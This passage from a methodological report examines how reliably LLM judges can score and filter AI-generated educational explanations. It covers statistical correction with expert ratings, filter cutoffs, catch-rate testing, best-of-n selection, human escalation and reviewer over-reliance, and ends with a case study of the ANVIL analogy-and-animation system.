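With PPI++ and unlimited judge scores, n expert ratings give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − r²) expert ratings would give alone, where r is the correlation between judge and experts. The judge in the pass-rate example has an r of 0.6, so 100 ratings are equivalent to about 156. At EduVideoBench's correlation of 0.39, they would be equivalent to 118. At GPT-4o's 0.87 on the warmth of tutoring replies, they would be equivalent to about 400, although that correlation comes from only 40 replies.

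Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the correction can at best halve the number of expert ratings needed, however many items the judge scores.

The proof assumes that the experts and the judge both give pass/fail verdicts, that the experts rate a uniformly random sample, and that the method gives the right answer on average. "No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with experts on at least half of the items, but that its agreement rate is no higher than the share of the generator's output that is good. A program that passed everything would agree with the experts at exactly that rate, so the limit applies to judges that do no better than automatic approval.

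Such a judge can still be informative. Suppose 10 of 100 explanations are bad, and a judge fails all 10 along with 10 good ones. It agrees with the experts on 90 explanations, as many as if it had approved everything. Its squared correlation with the expert ratings is 0.44, so each expert rating combined with the judge's scores is as informative as 1.8 expert ratings alone, which is close to the limit.

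The limit doesn't apply to the judge in the pass-rate example, because it agrees with experts on 88% of items and only 79% of the items are good. It still saves less than half of the ratings. In experiments on multiple-choice exam questions with pass/fail scores, Dorner and colleagues found a factor above two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The limit rises when judging is easier than generating. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, for example, the limit is four. Giving the judge an expert's reference answer could make judging easier in this way. Sampling each subject separately can also help, though the gains in Dorner and colleagues' tests were usually small.

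The limit matters most for good generators. If 95% of a generator's explanations are fit to use, the limit applies unless the judge agrees with experts more than 95% of the time.

Arawjo considers a judge worth using for this purpose if r² is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. Even at 0.4, with 30 expert ratings and 300 judge scores for each group being compared, the corrected estimate is only as precise as one based on 47 expert ratings alone. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert ratings per group and refuses to calculate a correction with fewer than 15. If a collection has only 60 items, having experts rate all of them may be simpler.

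Correcting scores without expert ratings requires a stronger assumption. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) corrects several models' labels against each other. This works if the models' errors are unrelated after accounting for the true answer and features of the item, such as its difficulty. AI judges share many mistakes, so the assumption is risky, and the paper says methods that use expert labels are preferable where people can collect them.

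### When to recalibrate

A correction applies to one judge, with one prompt, scoring one kind of material. When the judge changes, the team can check the new version without new ratings by running it on the items that experts have already rated. This check is worth doing even for a minor update. Zheng and colleagues expected scores for single answers to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, and DeShong and colleagues warn that a chosen judge can be out of date within months. If the team records the exact model version and prompt, it can tell when a check is due.

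A team that only wants to know whether the new judge is better than the old one needs even fewer expert ratings. When the two judges give the same verdict, they are either both right or both wrong, so experts need to rate only the items on which the judges disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this principle to test updated models in general. This method doesn't show how accurate either version is overall.

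A new generator requires new expert ratings, because a judge may catch a larger or smaller share of its mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading a correction made for an earlier generator can be. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

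| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected pass rate, same correction for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate correction for each | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using one correction for both generators made the error much worse. For Mistral Large, g + b − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Separate corrections at least identified the better generator but overstated its lead. Fiedler advises reporting g + b − 1 for each generator and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between generators.

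The subject also matters. On maths questions, the same figures for Mistral Large were 0.52 and 0.40, much closer together. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mark 11 models' answers to Japanese middle-school exams. Across the models, its marks correlated with human marks at 0.90 in science and 0.60 in maths, but near zero in Japanese. The Japanese result rests on only four questions, but checking the judge in science alone would have given no warning of a possible problem.

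A new age group can also invalidate a correction, even if the judge, generator and subject stay the same. For example, a judge that overlooks undefined terms would miss a larger share of the bad explanations for a younger class, so a correction based on older students' material would overstate how many of the younger class's explanations were fit to use.

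## Using a judge as a first filter

Unlike correcting a pass rate, using a judge as a first filter changes which explanations reach a class, because the judge rejects some candidates before anyone has read them. The results depend on the judge's catch rate (the share of inadequate candidates it rejects), its false rejection rate (the share of adequate ones it rejects), and how common inadequate candidates are. The judge's average agreement with experts is a poor guide to any of these.

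### What gets through and what is lost

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 explanations, and experts would call 120 of them inadequate. A strict judge catches 80% of the bad explanations and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. A lenient judge catches 30% and wrongly rejects 2%.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad explanations rejected | 96 | 36 |
| Good explanations rejected | 88 | 18 |
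| Explanations passed | 816 | 946 |
| Bad explanations passed | 24 | 84 |
| Share of passed explanations that are bad | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| Agreement with experts | 88.8% | 89.8% |

The lenient judge agrees with the experts slightly more often but approves three and a half times as many bad explanations. Approving everything would produce 88% agreement. However, 88 of the 184 explanations the strict judge rejected were good.

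The same strict judge gives very different results with a better or worse generator.

| Bad explanations per 1,000 | Share of passed explanations that are bad | Share of rejected explanations that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 86% |
| 120 | 2.9% | 48% |
| 500 | 18% | 11% |

A filter saves little work with a good generator if people still read everything that passes. Without a filter, reviewers read 1,000 explanations to find 880 good ones, or 1.14 for each good one. With the strict judge, they read 816 to find 792, or 1.03 for each good one, a saving of 9% per good explanation. With a generator that gets half its explanations wrong, the saving is 39%. With a good generator, a filter saves a lot of work only if the explanations that pass skip review, and then the 24 bad ones reach students.

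The study app Campus AI already uses a panel of models to filter the exercises it generates. The panel rejects about 36% of them, according to *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026). Eight experienced teachers of Advanced Placement courses (college-level courses in American high schools) rated 446 exercises that had passed. They called 86.5% good and 2.2% factually incorrect, and found most of the rest confusing, irrelevant, or open to more than one right answer.

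These ratings show the quality of the exercises students receive, but the paper gives no ratings of rejected exercises, so we don't know what share of the less-than-good exercises the panel rejected. Out of 1,000 exercises, 640 would pass, and about 86 of those would be less than good. If all 360 rejected exercises were also less than good, the panel would have rejected 81% of the less-than-good exercises. If the rejected exercises were no worse than those that passed, it would have rejected 36%, the same as rejecting at random.

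### Setting the cutoff

The right cutoff depends on what a review costs and what a missed error costs. Suppose reading an explanation takes three minutes, and a bad one that reaches the class costs a teacher an hour of correcting and reteaching. A review is then worth doing when the chance that the explanation is bad exceeds 3/60, or 5%. In general, an explanation deserves a review when

chance that it is bad > cost of a review / cost of a missed error

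This assumes that the reviewer always spots the problem. If reviewers spot only half of the problems, the threshold doubles to 10%.

On these figures, a school could use the strict judge, have people read its 184 rejections, and let everything else through. That would take 184 × 3 + 24 × 60 = 1,992 minutes, compared with 3,000 minutes to read all 1,000 explanations. Using the lenient judge in the same way would take about 5,200 minutes, which is worse than having no filter. If each missed error took up 200 minutes instead of 60, even the strict judge would lead to a total of 5,352 minutes, and it would be faster for people to read everything.

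The average error rate for everything that passed can hide a group that still needs review. Suppose the strict judge gave 616 of its 816 passes a 5 and the other 200 a 4, and that six of the 5s and 18 of the 4s were bad. A 5 then has a 1% chance of being bad, and a 4 has a 9% chance. Having people read the 4s as well takes 600 minutes and prevents 18 errors worth 1,080 minutes. Like any conversion of a judge's scores, working out these chances requires expert ratings at each score.

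The school also has to decide what to do with rejected explanations. Reading all 184 takes about nine hours and recovers 88 good ones, so generating replacements may take less time. Losing the 88 is harmless if they are ordinary explanations, but less so if the judge keeps rejecting the same unusual kind.

### Testing the catch rate

A judge needs to catch 29 out of 29 known-bad explanations to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 90% of bad explanations. A judge with a true catch rate of 90% would catch all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and a judge with a lower rate would do so even less often. If the judge misses one, it needs to catch 45 out of 46 to support the same claim, and if it misses two, 59 out of 61. To support a catch rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, it needs to catch 59 out of 59.

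A judge that catches 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of getting the perfect score needed to pass the 29-item test, so it makes sense to collect more than 29 items. Each kind of fault also needs its own test, because catching 29 wrong facts is no evidence that the judge will notice a missing step.

At a 12% error rate, finding 29 real failures takes a random sample of about 240 explanations. Inventing failures would avoid the need for such a large sample, but they may be too easy to catch. In Landesberg's chat data, the GPT-5 judge's scores put a pair of answers in the right order 98% of the time when one came from a model instructed to be unhelpful, but only 68% of the time when both were ordinary and the judge scored them differently. Including the deliberately bad answers raised the judge's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between ordinary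 ones.

Invented examples of bad teaching material can miss failures that occur in real material. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, used GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to screen maths problems and comments on essays. The judges accepted multiple-choice questions with no correct option, problems that referred to a missing diagram, and comments telling students to add something that was already elsewhere in the essay. A teacher inventing bad explanations of the seasons would probably include the misconception that they are caused by the Earth's changing distance from the Sun, but might not think to include a reference to a missing diagram.

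A good compromise is to read a few hundred real outputs, list their faults, and insert those faults into otherwise good explanations. The test should also include outputs with real faults. If the judge catches 28 of 30 inserted faults but only 6 of 12 real ones, the real ones are a better guide to what it will miss, even though there are fewer of them.

### Keeping the best of several candidates

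Some filters generate several candidates for one task and keep the one with the highest score. If quality and scores both follow a bell curve, the expected gain over a random pick is

gain = r × expected maximum of n candidates

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and quality, and the gain is in standard deviations of quality.

| Candidates | Perfect judge | r = 0.39 | r = 0.25 |
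|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The vision-language judges' correlation with specialists is 0.39 across all EduVideoBench clips. For clips from one generator, the range of correlations includes 0.25. A judge with a correlation of 0.39 gains less by choosing from 16 candidates than a perfect judge would by choosing from three.

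Even so, a weak judge can be useful as a first filter. If 12% of candidates are bad, the model predicts that the judge's top pick from 16 will be bad only about 2% of the time if the correlation is 0.39, and about 5% of the time if it is 0.25. This prediction assumes that the drafts vary independently. If all 16 explanations of summer say that the Earth is closer to the Sun then, the judge's pick will contain that error too.

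The formula also implies that the share of the possible gain a judge achieves equals the judge's correlation with quality among candidates for the same task. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 chat prompts fits this prediction well.

| Judge | Correlation among answers to the same prompt | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 44% |
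| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

The newest judge did much better than the others, so the 21% that GPT-5 captured in the main experiment isn't a limit on what judges can do. But most of these answers came from different models or different instructions. In a pilot with 24 prompts, all the answers to a prompt came from the same generator, as they usually would in a school's system. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2% of the possible gain. Twenty-four prompts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a good reason to test a judge on several drafts of the same explanation.

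Asking the judge to compare drafts doesn't always help either. Comparison greatly improved choices between two answers, but in a stricter test with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. A larger set also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for AI research agents, found that judges were less accurate at picking the verified result from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative at a time.

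Picking the top scorer from a larger pool selects more strongly for the judge's errors as well as for quality. A high score can come from a good explanation or from something the judge overrates, such as length, polish or a familiar style. With a correlation of 0.39 between score and quality, the winner among 16 candidates is on average 0.69 standard deviations above the mean in quality, but 1.63 above the mean in the part of the score unrelated to quality. Increasing the pool to 100 candidates adds 0.29 to the first figure and 0.68 to the second. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality, and by more as the number of candidates grows.

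The bell-curve model may even overestimate the quality of the highest-scoring candidates. If a few candidates have features that the judge badly overrates, a larger pool is more likely to contain one of them, and the winner's quality could fall as the pool grows. A school can check this by having teachers rate the winners from pools of 4, 16 and 64 without knowing which pool each came from.

### What selection may do to variety

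A filter works on one candidate at a time, so it can approve 50 good maths problems that all ask students to do the same thing. Generated material can be narrow even before any selection. Tan and colleagues compared 1,477 practice problems from an established curriculum with problems that six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote for the same units. They found that 49% of the curriculum's problems asked students to compute an answer, compared with 81% of the models'. Fewer than 1% of the models' problems asked students to analyze someone's reasoning, and fewer than 1% asked them to connect two representations, such as an equation and a graph.

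Essay comments showed the same pattern. Mechanical fixes, such as spelling corrections, appeared in 48% of teachers' comments and 73% of the models'. Asking for varied responses reduced the share of computing problems to 64%, but much of the new variety was in wording and numbers.

Tan and colleagues' screening of acceptable items suggests how choosing the highest-scoring candidates could narrow the range further, though they didn't test this. The screening accepted every essay comment by GPT-5.2 and about 88% of the teachers' comments. It rightly rejected some comments, such as "same comment as earlier," but it also rejected legitimate ones of kinds that models seldom write, including friendly praise and very short corrections like "comma after to." The judges also rejected comments that pointed out a contradiction with an earlier part of the essay.

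Even a modest bias against unusual material can have a large effect when only the top-scoring candidate is kept. Suppose 3 of 16 maths problems ask students to find the mistake in a worked solution, and these three are as good as the other 13. If the judge scores them half a standard deviation lower on average, it will pick one of them about 8% of the time, compared with 19% for an unbiased judge.

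Teachers can prevent much of this by deciding the mix in advance. For example, they could ask for ten computing problems, five that analyze a mistake, and five that connect a graph to an equation, then select within each group. Each kind then stays in the set even if the judge scores it low. The judge can still favor the most conventional problem within each group, so someone should look at the finished set as a whole.

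### Sending uncertain cases to people

A filter can also pass candidates when the judge's confidence is high and send the rest to a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method with a statistical guarantee for a target the user chooses, such as 85% agreement with people. The judge compares pairs of answers and reports its confidence in each choice, and the software accepts only choices with confidence above a cutoff.

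The software sets the cutoff using about 500 pairs that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict cutoff and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates how high the judge's true rate of disagreement with people could plausibly be, and it stops before that figure exceeds the permitted rate. In the experiments, this procedure had at least a 90% chance of producing a cutoff that kept disagreement within the permitted rate.

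Asking a judge how sure it is doesn't work well. On one set of chat answers, GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence differed from its actual agreement with people by an average of about 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues instead ran the model five times, each time showing it examples of one person's preferences, and averaged the results, so confidence fell when the runs disagreed. This method reduced the average gap to about 10 points.

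The full system tried Mistral 7B first, then GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4 Turbo, moving to a stronger model only when the previous one's confidence was too low. If no model's confidence was high enough, the system left the pair undecided.

| Material | Target agreement | Share of pairs the system decided |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | 80% | 79% |
| Chat answers | 85% | 63% |
| Summaries | 90% | 56% |

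GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on about 78% of the chat pairs when it had to decide all of them. Raising the target to 85% agreement meant leaving more than a third of the pairs for people to decide. These models are old, and stronger ones could probably decide more pairs at the same target.

People also found the undecided pairs harder. On average, 82% of people chose the majority's answer on those pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs the system decided. Sending such cases to people makes sense, but one reviewer may not be enough to settle them.

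When a judge is used as a filter, the guarantee should cover only the explanations it passes, for example by requiring that at most 3% of its confident passes are bad. Agreement with experts is the wrong thing to guarantee, because when 88% of explanations are good, a judge can reach an 88% agreement target by confidently passing everything. Supporting the 3% limit with 95% confidence takes 99 confident passes that experts have rated, none of them bad, or more if some are bad.

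Disagreement between models can also show when a case needs human review. In *Mitigating AI Risks in Computing Education via LLM-Driven Lecture Video Curation*, Tang, Vassar and Renzella (2026) had models choose clips from recorded programming lectures to answer students' questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large then used transcripts to score the clips from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Tang and colleagues accepted the average only if the three scores were within one point of each other. This was true for 90% of the scores for Gemini's clips, 80% for GPT 5.4 Pro's, 70% for Qwen3.5's and 83% for those the lecturer chose.

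Tang and colleagues left the unsettled scores out of their averages, which can make the averages misleading. GPT 5.4 Pro received a 5.0 for avoiding repetition, but the judges had disagreed on four of the five questions, so the average comes from only one. A school using this rule as a filter should send a teacher both the unsettled cases and those where the scores straddle the cutoff. For example, scores of 3, 4 and 4 satisfy the rule, but with a cutoff of 4 the judges disagree about whether to pass the clip.

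No expert checked the judges' scores, so the study can't show that the accepted scores were more accurate. Tan and colleagues offer better evidence that split verdicts deserve attention. They reviewed all 1,616 maths problems on which their three judges had disagreed, and overturned the majority verdict on 26%. Any rule based on doubt or disagreement would still miss mistakes that all the judges share.

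### Reviewers who follow the judge

A filter may also change how carefully people read. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labeled themes in community conversations, some with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but most groups that received them felt more confident. Workers often adopted the suggested labels, which changed the overall results. The models also appeared to perform better when tested against these labels. Similarly, an audit in which reviewers see the judge's verdicts would make the judge look more reliable than it is.

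Teachers also leave most AI drafts unchanged. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) studied 1,349 drafts of feedback that 117 teachers could accept, edit or rewrite before students saw them. The teachers accepted 78% without edits, and about half of the teachers never edited one. This doesn't prove they deferred too much, since many drafts may have been fine and some teachers saw only a few. But the most active tenth of teachers changed about two-thirds of their drafts, so the feedback a student receives may depend heavily on which teacher reviews it.

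If reviewers trust the judge too much, more bad explanations can reach students than with no filter. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of bad explanations when they read without a judge, but only 60% of those the judge has already passed. Without a filter, 12 of the 120 bad explanations reach students. The lenient judge passes 84, and reviewers miss 40% of those, so about 34 reach students. With the strict judge, about 10 do, which is hardly better than with no filter. With the strict judge and reviewers as careful as before, only two or three would.

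Several projects have tried to keep reviewers independent of the model. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels facts about speakers from their words, people see the model's label only after making their own judgment. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) shows the judge's label from the start, but reviewers have to choose a label from the rubric instead of clicking to approve. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a system for historical documents, shows people two conflicting model outputs, so they have no single suggestion to accept.

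Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided is the safest of these options, because the verdict can't influence the decision. Reviewers lose any time a good suggestion might have saved, but Schroeder and colleagues found no time savings. A school can also mix a few explanations it knows are bad into the review queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

### Checking both piles

A filter needs random checks of both what it passes and what it rejects. Beauchesne and colleagues checked only what passed, which shows the quality of what students see but not how much good material the filter throws away, or whether that material is of a particular kind.

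Estimating the catch rate takes both checks, with each result weighted by the size of its pile. Suppose experts read 100 of the strict judge's passes and 100 of its rejections, and find 3 bad explanations among the passes and 52 among the rejections. There are 816 passes and 184 rejections in total, so the samples imply about 24 bad explanations among the passes and 96 among the rejections, which gives a catch rate of 80%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 52 out of 55, or 95%.

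*RARE* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The project used a model to filter generated questions about finance, patents and law. Eight researchers then checked equal numbers of passed and rejected questions. For the first stage of filtering, they found 8 bad questions among 120 passes and 51 good ones among 120 rejections. The paper reports a catch rate of 90%, which would be right if the filter rejected half of all questions. If it rejected only a tenth, the catch rate would be 49%. The researchers accepted many false rejections on purpose, because a flawed question would harm their benchmark more than a missing good one.

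A small error rate can also mean many mistakes when the pile is large. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software research, Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 papers and excluded 2,067. People checked 207 of the exclusions and found one mistake, a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the 1,860 unchecked exclusions would include about nine relevant papers, but the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 50. The screen kept only about 110 relevant papers, so missing nine would be minor, but missing 50 would mean losing almost a third of the relevant literature.

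The strict judge's audit is similarly uncertain. Finding 3 bad explanations among 100 that passed is compatible with a true rate of 0.6% to 8.5%, and so with a catch rate of about 58% to 95%. Adding later audits' results narrows both ranges, as long as the judge, prompt and generator stay the same.

### When a filter is reasonable

A filter is most useful when the generator produces a lot of bad material and the faults are easy to check. It then saves reviewers a lot of reading, and rejecting a good draft does little harm because the generator can write another. Checking the factual accuracy of school-level explanations is a promising use, since Gemini 2.5 Pro caught at least 93% of the inaccurate explanations in Irigoyen's dataset. But the faults in that dataset were invented, so a school would still need to test the judge on its own generator's mistakes.

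If a school lets items that pass the judge skip human review, it should know how often the judge catches each serious kind of fault, have people read the uncertain cases, and keep checking random samples of passed and rejected items. Missed errors should also be easy to fix, as with a weak practice question in a large bank, which students can report and a teacher can remove the same day.

The case against a filter is that it saves little work when the generator is good and people still read what passes. It can also make those people less careful and the material less varied. For some criteria, there is too little evidence that judges can assess them reliably. Judges have matched experts poorly on whether an explanation goes deep enough and whether a generated video's content is correct. A filter on those criteria would pass or reject candidates largely regardless of their quality.

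A judge can still help in such cases as a second reader. In *WhoSaidIt*, the model found several examples that human annotators had overlooked. A teacher could read every explanation first, then look again at those where the judge found a problem. This saves no reading time, but the teacher still reads any bad explanations the judge misses.

A person should read every item when a single error could hurt someone or affect a student's grade, as with instructions for a chemistry experiment or questions for a final exam. They should also do so after the generator or age group changes, until new ratings show that the judge still works. The same applies to small batches. At the error rate used here, about five of a teacher's 40 explanations would be bad, which is too few to test a judge, and the teacher can read all 40 in two hours.

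## A worked case: screening computing analogies and animations

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the software company JetBrains built *ANVIL*, which turns a computing concept into an analogy and then a short animation. Teachers rated some of its output, a model judged the analogies, and the researchers concluded that the model could filter large numbers of candidate analogies. Their paper gives enough detail to test that conclusion.

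### From a definition to an animation

The user supplies a concept and its definition. GPT-4o then picks a familiar situation and must match every property in the definition to something in that situation. For model-view-controller, a common way of dividing up a program, ANVIL chose a restaurant. The view takes the customer's order, the controller carries it to the kitchen like a waiter, and the model prepares the dish.

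Next, GPT-4o lists the objects to draw and writes a screenplay describing where they appear, how they move and what text goes with them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turns the screenplay into Manim code. In early experiments that went straight from analogy to code, objects overlapped and the story was inconsistent.

If the code has errors, a model has up to three rounds to repair it. In a test of 50 scripts, 38 ran without errors immediately and the other 12 did after repair. But a script that runs without errors can still draw something misleading.

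### What the educators agreed on

Eight university professors and three PhD candidates, all of whom had taught computing, rated an analogy and an animation for each of nine topics, including stacks, recursion and merge sort. They used four-point scales with no neutral option. The researchers also grouped the ratings into inadequate (1 or 2) and adequate (3 or 4).

| Criterion | What the educators rated | AC1, adequate or not |
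|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the analogy includes the concept's properties | 0.77 |
| Mapping | Whether its parts correspond logically to the concept | 0.71 |
| Alignment | Whether the animation matches the written analogy | 0.75 |
| Visual clarity | Whether the animation is well laid out and readable | 0.45 |

On the full scales, alpha was 0.15 or lower for every criterion, mostly because educators differed over whether something deserved a 3 or a 4. Grouping the ratings raised alpha to 0.18 at most. AC1 was much higher because most ratings were adequate.

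The researchers took the AC1 values to mean that educators agreed well enough about analogies for a model to imitate their judgments, but not about the look of a video. They therefore had a model judge the text. For the videos, they checked only whether each animation followed its screenplay.

The AC1 values don't support this distinction very well. The published figures imply that educators rated about 90% of the analogies adequate for coverage and about 73% of the animations adequate for clarity. Raters who assigned "adequate" at random at those rates would agree 83% of the time on coverage and 60% on clarity. The educators agreed 81% and 67% of the time, so they were no better than chance at agreeing on which analogies left something out, and slightly better than chance at agreeing on which animations were unclear.

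Another reason the researchers didn't score video quality was that animations can fail in many ways and realistic bad examples are hard to invent. The concern is fair, although ANVIL's own code makes some failures easy to create, as described below.

The educators also saw each animation with its analogy, while the judge received only the text. A good animation may have led some educators to rate the analogy higher.

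### Scoring an analogy property by property

The judge, GPT-5.2, receives the concept's definition and the analogy. It lists the concept's properties and scores each one for coverage, from 1 (missing) to 4 (comprehensively covered), and for mapping, from 1 (misleading) to 4 (robust). It also quotes the words in the analogy that support each score.

This might work as follows for an invented analogy between a stack and a pile of pancakes. A stack stores data so that a program can add or remove items only at the top.

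| Property of a stack | In the analogy | Coverage | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items are in order | Pancakes lie on top of each other | 4 | 4 |
| New items go on top | The cook adds each pancake to the top | 4 | 4 |
| The newest item comes off first | Diners take the top pancake | 4 | 4 |
| A program can look at the top item without removing it | Diners can see the top pancake | 3 | 3 |
| A program can't reach the items below | Not mentioned | 1 | – |
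| **Average** | | **3.2** | **3.75** |

The mapping score is an average over only the properties that the analogy covers. The software averages three runs of the judge and rounds to the nearest whole number, so this analogy would get 3 for coverage and 4 for mapping. It would pass on both, even though it omits the restriction that defines a stack.

An analogy can also pass with misleading statements in it. If this one said that diners may pull a pancake from the middle, the last property would get a 1 for mapping, and the average would be 3.2, which still rounds to 3. Even an analogy with two misleading mappings and three robust ones would average 2.8 and pass.

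The property scores are therefore more useful than the totals. A lecturer could reject or rewrite any analogy with a 1 on an essential property, whatever its average. The lecturer should also write the list of properties, because a judge that writes its own list can't mark an analogy down for omitting a property that the list also omits.

### Three invented failures

The educators had rated most of the nine analogies highly, which left few bad ones to test the judge on, so the researchers added three deliberately incorrect analogies. On the four-point scales, the judge's scores agreed with the educators' median ratings at an alpha of 0.66 for coverage and 0.67 for mapping. On adequate-or-not labels, alpha was 1.00 for coverage and 0.81 for mapping.

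These high values depend on very few items. If the test set was the nine real analogies plus the three invented ones, an alpha of 0.81 means the judge and the reference labels both rejected the same three analogies and disagreed about one other. The three rejected by both were probably the invented ones. The disputed one may have been the analogy for binary search trees, which had the lowest ratings, but the paper doesn't identify it. It refers readers to a public replication package for the evaluation materials.

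If the judge caught all three bad analogies, the exact 95% interval for its catch rate is 29% to 100%. If the disputed analogy was also bad and the judge missed it, the interval is 19% to 99%. To show that it catches at least 90% of bad analogies, the judge would need to catch 29 out of 29.

The paper also doesn't report whether the educators rated the invented analogies. If the researchers labeled them bad because they had written them to be bad, some of the reported agreement with experts is actually agreement with the researchers.

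How the researchers made the bad analogies also matters. They followed *ParallelPARC* (2024), which tested models on two kinds of false analogy between scientific processes. Easy ones paired a process with an unrelated one. Hard ones swapped two events that depend on each other in a true analogy, so that, for example, a submarine interpreted an echo before sending out any sound. GPT-4 rejected 93% of the easy ones but only 35% of the hard ones.

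GPT-5.2 is much newer and may do far better on both. Still, a judge could reject an analogy between a stack and a bus timetable but accept one in which a cook always serves the oldest pancake first. The pancake analogy has the right objects but describes a queue, where the first item added is the first to leave.

Real failures can be just as subtle. For *Flawed but Memorable* (2026), researchers generated analogies based on computing students' interests and left any flaws in place for the students to find. One analogy compared a linked list, a chain of items in which each points to the next, to a circular route. But the students were learning about singly linked lists, which, unlike a circular route, have an end. A judge should be tested on examples like this, because a lecturer in a hurry could easily miss them.

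The researchers then ran the judge on the 50 analogies from the earlier test of the code. It passed 88% on coverage and 92% on mapping, so between 40 and 44 of the 50 passed on both. The paper reports no expert ratings of these analogies. If the judge rejects 29% of analogies with inadequate coverage and none with adequate coverage, an 88% pass rate would mean that about 59% had adequate coverage.

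GPT-4o wrote the analogies and GPT-5.2 judged them. Both are OpenAI models, so family preference may also have raised the pass rates. Scoring the same 50 with a judge from another developer would be an easy way to check.

### Reconstructing a screenplay from a video

To check a video, Gemini 3.0 Pro receives the animation without its screenplay. It divides the video into scenes and lists the objects, actions and on-screen text in each, using the same format as ANVIL's screenplays. GPT-5.2 compares this reconstruction with the intended screenplay and gives each scene three scores from 1 to 4. The software averages the scores across scenes and across three runs, then rounds the averages. The table shows the results for 50 videos.

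| What the judge compared | Videos scoring 3 or 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes and their order | 94% | 3.44 |
| Objects | 88% | 2.96 |
| Actions and their order | 52% | 2.52 |

If the screenplay has a waiter carry an order to the kitchen but the reconstruction omits this, the code may have left the movement out or Gemini may have missed it. Gemini samples one frame per second by default, so a half-second movement can fall between two frames. The comparison can also go wrong if the reconstruction reads "a circle moves right" and GPT-5.2 doesn't match the circle to the waiter.

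Small errors of this kind could change the result a lot, because the average action score is almost exactly 2.5, the cutoff. If the scores follow a bell curve and reconstruction errors lowered each score by a quarter of a point, the true pass rate for actions would be about 68%.

Errors in reconstruction are plausible. In *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a demanding test of video understanding, Gemini 3 Pro answered 57% of questions correctly from the frames alone and 66% with sound, compared with 95% for people. ANVIL's animations are much simpler than most videos in that test, so Gemini's error rate on them may be lower.

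The reconstruction can also make a video look better than it is by including actions that never appeared. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 videos with a segment removed. The task was to describe only the visible actions, which Gemini did 38% of the time and people did 78% of the time. Gemini also reported nothing unusual in a reversed video of water being poured. A model like this might report that the waiter walked to the kitchen, even if the animation didn't show it, because waiters usually do.

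Researchers could measure both kinds of error by deleting a movement from the Manim script, rendering the video again, and checking whether the action score falls. They could create other faults by reversing two steps or making a label disappear too soon. People could describe 20 of the original videos to show how often Gemini misses actions that are there. Software could also log every movement in the script, though a log wouldn't show whether a student could see the movement clearly.

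A video can follow its screenplay perfectly and still teach badly. Nine of the educators later discussed ANVIL in focus groups, where they criticized an animation that depicted a stack as a pile of pancakes. The animation showed every pancake at once, which made it less obvious that a program can reach only the top item. It also made looking at the top item, a standard stack operation, seem pointless.

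If the screenplay called for the whole pile to be visible, the video check would miss the problem, and so would the text judge, which reads the analogy and not the screenplay. The system has no check on whether the screenplay preserves the concept's properties. Since a screenplay is text, a judge could score it property by property before anyone renders a video, but those scores would need a separate test against experts' judgments.

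### What a lecturer could do now

Lecturers can already use ANVIL to get ideas for analogies. It has a public website, and the researchers have released its code and prompts. In *Teaching with Generative AI Tools You Can Use Today*, Denny, Leinonen and colleagues (2026) presented it to computing teachers as "a collaborator, not an autopilot (yet)" and warned that it might still require manual work.

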